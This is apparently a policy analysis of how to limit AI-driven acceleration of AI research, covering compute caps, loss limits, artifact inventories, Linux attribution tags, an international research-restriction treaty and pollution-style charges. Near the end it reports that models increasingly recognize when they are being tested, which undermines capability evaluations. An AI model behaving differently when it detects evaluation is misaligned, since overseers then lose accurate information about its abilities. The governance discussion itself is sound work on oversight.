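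The AI Futures Project estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The main assumption is that Anthropic postpones the pretraining run but continues its other research. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

The gap between six weeks and three days is plausible if better methods keep arriving during the delay. The January run can use everything Anthropic's staff and agents have found since November, plus all new papers and improvements to public libraries. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes legal waiting periods but rejects a ban on training the next version, partly because unused improvements build up and take effect later. The rest of the field can also keep producing improvements while one company waits.

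The estimate depends heavily on how important one large pretraining run is compared with the research around it. If progress depends more on new pretrained models than the group thinks, the true delay could be much closer to six weeks. The group also expects very fast progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters thought AI would probably be able to take over AI research during 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

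Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and the forecasters could both be right, since Anthropic could lose a large part of its lead while the delay barely changes when somebody develops dangerous capabilities. If the six weeks improve security and alignment, they may be worthwhile even if they delay those capabilities by very few days.

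### Control at the point of training

Rules on developers have a practical advantage because thousands of people use AI to produce code, data and methods, but very few organizations can train the largest models. The companies that SB 53 covers spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A rule that made these companies account for everything that went into a training run would count the gains they inherit from others' AI-made work when they use it, without placing any duty on maintainers or universities.

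Such a rule works much better if it applies to all the large developers. In the earlier example of three laboratories that learn from each other, cutting everything each one takes in from its own research and from the others by 10 percent would lower the group's value from 1.10 to 0.99.

A rule applied at this point could limit either the AI share of the gain or the gain itself. The AI share is very uncertain, even for a company that evaluators have studied closely. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. They convert this to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, which gives an AI share of roughly 40 percent. But METR wouldn't be surprised by an overall speed-up of anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. If AI still accounted for 80 percent of the acceleration, the AI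 share could be anywhere from 19 to 58 percent, so Anthropic could be under a 25 percent limit or over a 50 percent one.

Limiting the total gain avoids this problem. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss, a measure of a model's prediction error, along with other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a certain milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. If a better library or a university's method lowers a model's loss, the improvement counts, whether a person or an AI made it.

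But pretraining loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it learns to solve problems and write code. If the university's method improved that stage, a limit on pretraining loss would not count the improvement. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a complete system would have to make up for this and other drawbacks.

Broader tests have problems too. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that Anthropic's benchmarking showed its Mythos models on a new, higher trend, while Epoch AI's showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. If a rule limited the pace of progress, whether a company had broken it could depend on the choice of test. A limit on total progress would also stop advances that people had made without any help from AI, so it would not be an attribution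 threshold.

Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap would restrict the laboratory's own experiments, whether people or AI agents ran them, and nobody would have to work out the AI share. It would do less to limit inherited gain, because a faster public software library lets the laboratory run more experiments on the same chips.

Computing thresholds have the same weakness. Suppose a model took 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train last year. With the 1.91-fold efficiency gain in the Birch example, an equally capable model would need only about 7.9 × 10²⁵ this year, below the American threshold. The leading laboratories will probably stay above the threshold, since they tend to use efficiency gains to train larger models, but the laboratories behind them may not need to cross it.

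Some capable models are already trained with far less compute than the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2 (2025), the model uses about 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3 percent of the threshold. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with Muon, the optimizer from the NanoGPT contest, and a duty that began at the threshold would not have covered that transfer from the contest to a large model. A lower threshold would cover more models of this kind, but it would also bind many more organizations and make the rule less simple.

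### The records a developer would need

To account for inherited gain, a developer would need records that none of these laws fully requires. SB 53 and the RAISE Act make developers keep the unredacted contents of published safety documents for five years, but not an inventory of what went into a model. A usable set would include:

- a dated list of the outside libraries, datasets, models and published methods behind each large training run, with exact versions and stored copies of the files;
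- whatever is known about AI's part in making each one, with "unknown" as a permitted answer, since much of this information would have to come from the makers through shared disclosure standards;
- logs of which internal models wrote or changed training code, and from what date staff and agents had access to them;
- results of training with and without each important item, at more than one scale, including failed and repeated runs.

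The access logs would cover the unreleased model. Under Annawang's proposal, the developer would file a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor before the waiting period starts. This would make the logs harder to falsify, because the auditor could compare the filing date with the model's first logged use.

A developer could measure how much the library update helped by running the same training job with the old and new versions, but this would not show which changes AI wrote. Using the university's method leaves no download record, so the only evidence may be a note an engineer made at the time. A rule would therefore have to require staff to log the source of a method before they test it.

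A developer could not test every combination of outside artifacts. With 20 artifacts, that would take more than a million training runs, while removing each one in turn would take 21, counting the run with all of them. The developer could instead run small-scale tests of the largest contributors, remove similar artifacts as a group, and report the rest as a range. The results would be rough but far better than anything an outsider could reconstruct later.

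Somebody would also have to check the records. Illinois's auditors could do this if the law required it, and so could the evaluators that Amodei wants inside every frontier company, with roughly the same access as employees. Fist and colleagues recommend that Congress require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated AI research, and those disclosures could include an inventory of outside artifacts. But their proposed thresholds would apply to automated research activities, so a company that did little of this research itself could stay below them while using a lot of AI-made work from elsewhere.

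## Rules aimed at the shared pool

A rule could also apply to the research commons itself. There are four main designs:

| Design | Who acts | What they need to know | What they decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure on entry | Maintainers and hosting sites | AI's part in each new contribution | Whether to accept it |
| Field-wide monitoring | A public agency | How fast the whole field is moving, and how much of that is due to AI | Whether to impose limits on all large developers |
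| Research restrictions | Governments that sign an agreement | Who is researching what, and which methods training runs use | Whether the work may go ahead or appear in print |
| A charge on the total | A regulator with power to tax | The gain across the whole field | How much each developer pays |

### Disclosure on entry

The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, tried detailed disclosure and gave it up within a year. The rule came out of a 2025 summit of kernel maintainers. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), Sasha Levin promised to write the policy down but did not commit to enforcing it. The rule took effect with Linux 7.0 and asked contributors for the "Assisted-by" line described earlier, naming the tool and model version.

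In July 2026, Christian Brauner proposed shortening the line to "Assisted-by: LLM", because naming models gave software companies free advertising and maintainers little useful information. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, asked other developers whether they agreed, and said that at least one maintainer was already deleting the lines before accepting patches. In the thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026), one developer wanted to abolish the requirement, calling the data flawed and its purpose unclear. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, replied that it was already useful for many patches.

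By September, the Linux kernel documentation had the short form. In October, Posch reported in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) that the project was dropping the requirement, and by early November the documentation no longer had a section on attribution. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. According to the news site LWN, quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), they suggested explaining this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches.

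Both changes made attribution harder. Without the model's name, an auditor can't connect a patch to a model of known ability. Cover letters stay in the mailing-list archive and normally don't enter the code's history, so a search of commits will miss them.

Contributors had to add only one line per patch to follow the rule, but maintainers had little use for these tags. In September, Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, joked that AI was to blame for an unusually large test version of Linux 7.3. Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, pointed out that the tags could have helped show whether AI was responsible, but nobody had checked them. People are unlikely to keep up a record for long if it is useful only to an outside regulator.

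Copyright may give projects their own reason to record which parts AI wrote. American law doesn't protect purely AI-generated text or code, and the US Copyright Office expects applicants to identify the human-written parts of a mixed work. LPAR argues that without such records nobody could enforce Linux's licence. That seems exaggerated, since people wrote most of the kernel before coding agents existed, but the problem will grow as AI writes more of it.

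Machine-readable inventories are a more ambitious form of disclosure. A *software bill of materials* lists a program's components, with their versions, suppliers and licences, in a format other programs can read. Two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, have extensions for AI models and datasets. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries published minimum contents for an AI system's list (G7, 2026). The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that these include a model's lineage and the provenance of its datasets. The list should also describe how developers produced each model's weights, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*.

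If developers filled in these lists, an auditor could download many of the links that ModSleuth had to reconstruct from papers and code. A bill of materials could show that a model used a certain dataset, but not how much the dataset improved the model or how much of that improvement was due to AI.

It is doubtful that developers would fill them in. Licence files are a fair guide, because they are much simpler and permissive licences have long required them. Jewitt and colleagues checked artifacts with permissive labels for both the full licence text and a copyright notice. Only 2.3 percent of datasets and 3.2 percent of models on Hugging Face had both, compared with 74.2 percent of applications on GitHub. The GitHub figure shows that developers can make a habit of documentation once people expect it and their tools check for it.

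A hosting site could speed this up by refusing uploads until the publisher had answered a few questions about AI's part in the work. That would cover far more artifacts than rules made project by project, and would take each publisher little effort. The main weakness is that the site can check whether publishers answered, but not whether they told the truth. If an honest answer brings extra scrutiny, some publishers will give a false one.

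### Monitoring the whole field

A public agency could measure AI's part in the progress of the field as a whole and act once it passed a set level. It wouldn't need to trace every contribution, since a good sample would do. It would need several kinds of data:

- the abilities and training efficiency of new models, which independent testers such as Epoch AI already estimate;
- AI's share of new public code, datasets and methods, from hosting sites and random samples of contributors;
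- the speed-up from AI inside companies, from their own experiments;
- similar information about foreign developers, from publications and intelligence agencies.

The third kind is the hardest to get and the most informative. Fist and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers spent about the same time, five to seven days, on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent and the people by 23 percent. Anthropic ran the test and chose to publish the results. An agency would need such results, including disappointing ones, from every large developer.

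Fist and colleagues want companies and industry bodies to publish more of this information. They would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year to fund monitoring and much other work, and have intelligence agencies track AI development abroad.

Fist and colleagues propose that, once a threshold is crossed, government encourage companies to move staff and computing power from the dangerous work to safety research or new uses of existing models. This response would also suit a field-wide trigger, and progress could still be much faster than it is today.

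A trigger of this kind would take effect late. If AI multiplies the pace of progress by k and the agency needs m months to detect this and act, the field gains (k − 1)m months of extra progress in the meantime. If the pace doubles and the agency needs a year of data and three months of analysis, the extra progress is fifteen months. The agency could act sooner on less data, but it would risk shutting down research because of a lucky run of new models or a large delivery of chips.

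Competition makes the delay worse. Suppose ten similar laboratories are together approaching the trigger. A laboratory that holds back on using AI loses all of the advantage it would have gained but lowers the field's total by at most a tenth, so each has a reason to use as much AI as possible before the limits begin. Contributors abroad can also raise the total past the trigger, even though the limits don't apply to them.

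### Restricting research and publication

Some researchers want to stop the most dangerous work before it enters the shared pool. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

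The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, 1 percent of the threshold in American state laws. It would also ban further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations. Inspectors would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, which could use only methods on an approved list. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would also be monitored.

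Limits on computing power alone would soon become ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, so anyone could train it without approval. Progress can also come in jumps, and the transformer alone may have cut the requirement by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at that rate. The draft therefore adds limits on research, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains.

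Article VIII of the draft covers four kinds of research:

- training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its abilities towards superintelligence, or dramatically cut the computing power needed to develop it;
- methods for training across scattered sites, or for evading the limits on computing power;
- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

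An international body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Governments would monitor controlled research and prevent prohibited research. They would also have to stop people from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

Article VIII would apply to the university and the library maintainers in the earlier examples, whom existing laws do not cover. It would apply in the same way whether a person or an AI agent found a method, so nobody would have to work out how much AI contributed.

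The words "significantly" and "dramatically" leave out small improvements, though, and these can add up. Seventy changes that each speed up training by 1 percent together double the speed, and AI agents are especially good at finding small improvements. An earlier version, Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It*, covered any improvement to frontier methods that made models more capable or their development more efficient. That wording would include small changes, but it would also classify thousands of routine software updates as restricted research.

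### How governments would check

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to verify such restrictions or make them easier to keep. For secret projects, the most promising are whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. The model for rewarding whistleblowers is an American financial regulator that gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. At known laboratories, AI systems could screen code for forbidden research and show inspectors only the suspicious parts. Authorities could also review papers before publication.

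Two of the methods would detect inherited gain directly. Inspectors could read the code of each large training run and look for unapproved methods. A group that had secretly found a better optimizer then couldn't use it on any monitored cluster. Inspectors could also test new models for gains that the permitted computing power and methods don't explain. But researchers can't yet predict a model's abilities well from what went into it, so Scher treats an unexplained gain only as a reason to investigate.

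The draft is weakest against small-scale research. Scher cites an earlier study of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the methods had required less computing power than eight H100s provide, which is half the draft's limit for unmonitored chips. Scher knows of no way to find all clusters this small. Some methods can be shown to work only in larger tests, which are easier to detect, but a discovery made in small tests could spread by word of mouth.

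The law might deter more people than inspectors could catch. Scher informally estimates that research effort would fall to 1 to 10 percent of its former level. If progress fell in proportion, the hundredfold drop in computing needs would take more than forty years instead of four. The estimate is speculative, and capable AI agents would weaken it, because one person with enough hidden chips could replace many of the researchers who stopped.

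The draft also makes inspections easy to block. A country must open a suspected site within 24 hours once the coalition's council calls for an inspection. But the council must decide by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The treaty banning chemical weapons, which the draft uses as a model, gives the inspected country no right to refuse. Each power would still have its own intelligence agencies, and a veto would look suspicious.

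### Objections to restricting research

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Much of computer science is done in public, so strangers can find errors and build on each other's work. Review before publication would slow that down, and reviewers would often have to guess where an idea might lead. A method that makes training cheaper for a leading laboratory also makes it cheaper for a hospital or a safety researcher. The draft exempts applications to limit the damage, but applications depend on general training methods.

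Free speech protections are a serious obstacle to restricting publication in the United States. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. In 1979, the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case as moot, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such secrecy violates the First Amendment. A ban on publishing training methods would be harder to defend, because it would cover far more people and a much less certain danger. Voluntary restraint avoids the legal problem. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with DNA, but they faced far less commercial competition than AI developers do.

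Security is another objection, because foreign inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets. Scher also warns that governments could misuse the monitoring of researchers for political repression. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. This reply is strong for anyone who shares that fear, but much weaker as a defence of the same powers for a more modest purpose, such as keeping AI's share of progress below one half.

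### Charging for the total

Environmental economists have long worked on a problem like that of the research commons. Fertilizer washes off many farms into one lake, and an inspector can measure the lake but can't tell which farm polluted it. Segerson (1988), in *Uncertainty and incentives for nonpoint pollution control*, proposed charging each farm according to the pollution in the water. The 1985 version of the paper gives each farm's payment as

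T = t(x − x₀) + k if x is above x₀

T = t(x − x₀) if x is at or below x₀

Here x is the measured pollution, x₀ is the target, t is a charge per unit and k is a fixed penalty for missing the target. If pollution is below the target, T is negative and the farm receives money.

Suppose three farms drain into a lake with a target of 100 tonnes of phosphate a year, and each tonne above the target does $1,000 of damage. The regulator sets t at $1,000 and k at zero. If the lake receives 110 tonnes, each farm pays $10,000. A farmer who can prevent one tonne for $600 will do so, because it lowers that farm's bill by $1,000. If the farms split a single bill, preventing a tonne would save the farmer only $333, so the farmer would leave it to the others. Charging each farm the full amount removes this incentive to free-ride.

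As a result, the farms pay $30,000 for $10,000 of damage. In a good year with 95 tonnes, the government pays them $15,000 for a benefit worth $5,000. A fixed penalty avoids those payouts. With k at $20,000 and t at zero, preventing a tonne saves the farmer an average of $1,000, the same as before, if it makes the lake 5 percentage points less likely to miss its target. Weather can still push the lake over the target and cost a careful farmer $20,000.

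Applied to AI, the charge would depend on how fast the whole field advanced. Suppose the target is 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and each of ten large developers pays $100 million for every point above it. If the field advanced by 18 points, each would pay $300 million. A developer whose AI-written training library would add a point to the field's progress would add $100 million to its own charge by publishing it, and would have to weigh that in deciding whether to publish. The regulator wouldn't need to know who had used the library. To charge only for AI-made progress, the regulator would also have to estimate AI's share, but only for the field as a whole.

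Setting the charge would still be difficult. Segerson's regulator has to know how much damage pollution does to society, how much each farm would have to spend to prevent it, and how each farm affects the lake. Nobody knows how much damage a point of AI capability does, and estimating each laboratory's effect on the field would require much of the information in Burtsev's reproduction matrix. AI progress also brings benefits that phosphate in a lake doesn't, so a charge set too high could do more harm than the progress it prevented.

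The charge doesn't work for volunteers. A student who speeds up a public library can't pay $300 million. At an affordable $100 a point, adding a tenth of a point would cost the student $10, too little to deter anyone. Segerson notes that farmers can escape the tax only by giving up farming, but a volunteer can avoid the charge by no longer contributing or by opening an account under another name. Many would probably stop contributing, including those whose work had nothing to do with AI capabilities.

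Foreign contributors can ignore the bill. If they added four points to the field's progress, each of the ten domestic developers would owe another $400 million for work it hadn't done and couldn't prevent. Some developers would move abroad. A charge could work only among a few large companies in countries that had all agreed to collect it.

Segerson and Wu (2003), in *Nonpoint Pollution Control*, study a cheaper version in which the regulator threatens to impose the tax only if farmers fail to meet the target voluntarily. If they meet it, the regulator doesn't have to pay for detailed information about each farm. The threat can work, but it may fail if taxes start from the target level, because a farmer who expects the others to do nothing can't meet the target alone and so has no reason to try. Starting the tax from a lower level makes failure more expensive and success more likely, but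 some farmers may then let others do their share. Segerson and Wu show that a retroactive tax can remove these bad outcomes. Lawmakers could make the same threat to a few AI companies, though most tax systems avoid taxing past behaviour.

### Limits that make attribution unnecessary

A cap on computing power or on a model's ability, such as the limit on loss that Pachocki proposed, does not require tracing commits, datasets and papers. It also gives developers no reason to hide AI's part in their work or move it to a partner.

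A cap on ability needs good tests, though. Scher notes that evaluators can't yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. Computing power is easier to measure than ability, but even ability is much easier to measure than AI's share of the research.

The main objection remains that caps also stop gains made by people. To compare a cap with an attribution threshold, suppose people alone would advance the field by G₀ points in a year. The cap limits the year's total gain to 15 points. The threshold allows at most a third of the total gain to be due to AI, so the total can't exceed 1.5 times G₀.

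| Gain from people alone (G₀) | AI gain allowed by the fixed cap | AI's share under the fixed cap | Total allowed by the attribution threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 9 points | 60% | 9 points |
| 10 points | 5 points | 33% | 15 points |
| 16 points | none, and people must cut back by 1 point | 0% | 24 points |

In a year when people make many discoveries, the fixed cap stops some of their work even if nobody uses AI. The attribution threshold allows all 16 points of their progress and another 8 from AI. Safety teams would then have to cope with 24 points in a year, whoever made them, so the fixed cap is the better rule for anyone worried about speed.

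There is still a case for treating human progress differently. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, and training more takes years, so progress that depends on them is unlikely to accelerate suddenly. People also tend to understand research they did themselves. Both advantages are lost under the fixed cap when human progress is slow. In the first row of the table, the cap lets AI produce 60 percent of the gain, which is bad if the worry is that people will lose track of how their systems work.

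The table also shows that an attribution threshold is a cap on total gain. If s is the largest share that AI may have, the cap is G₀/(1 − s). A regulator could therefore apply the threshold to the whole field with a single estimate of G₀, what people would have achieved alone, without tracing any artifact. That estimate would be very uncertain, and it would become harder to make each year as fewer researchers worked without AI.
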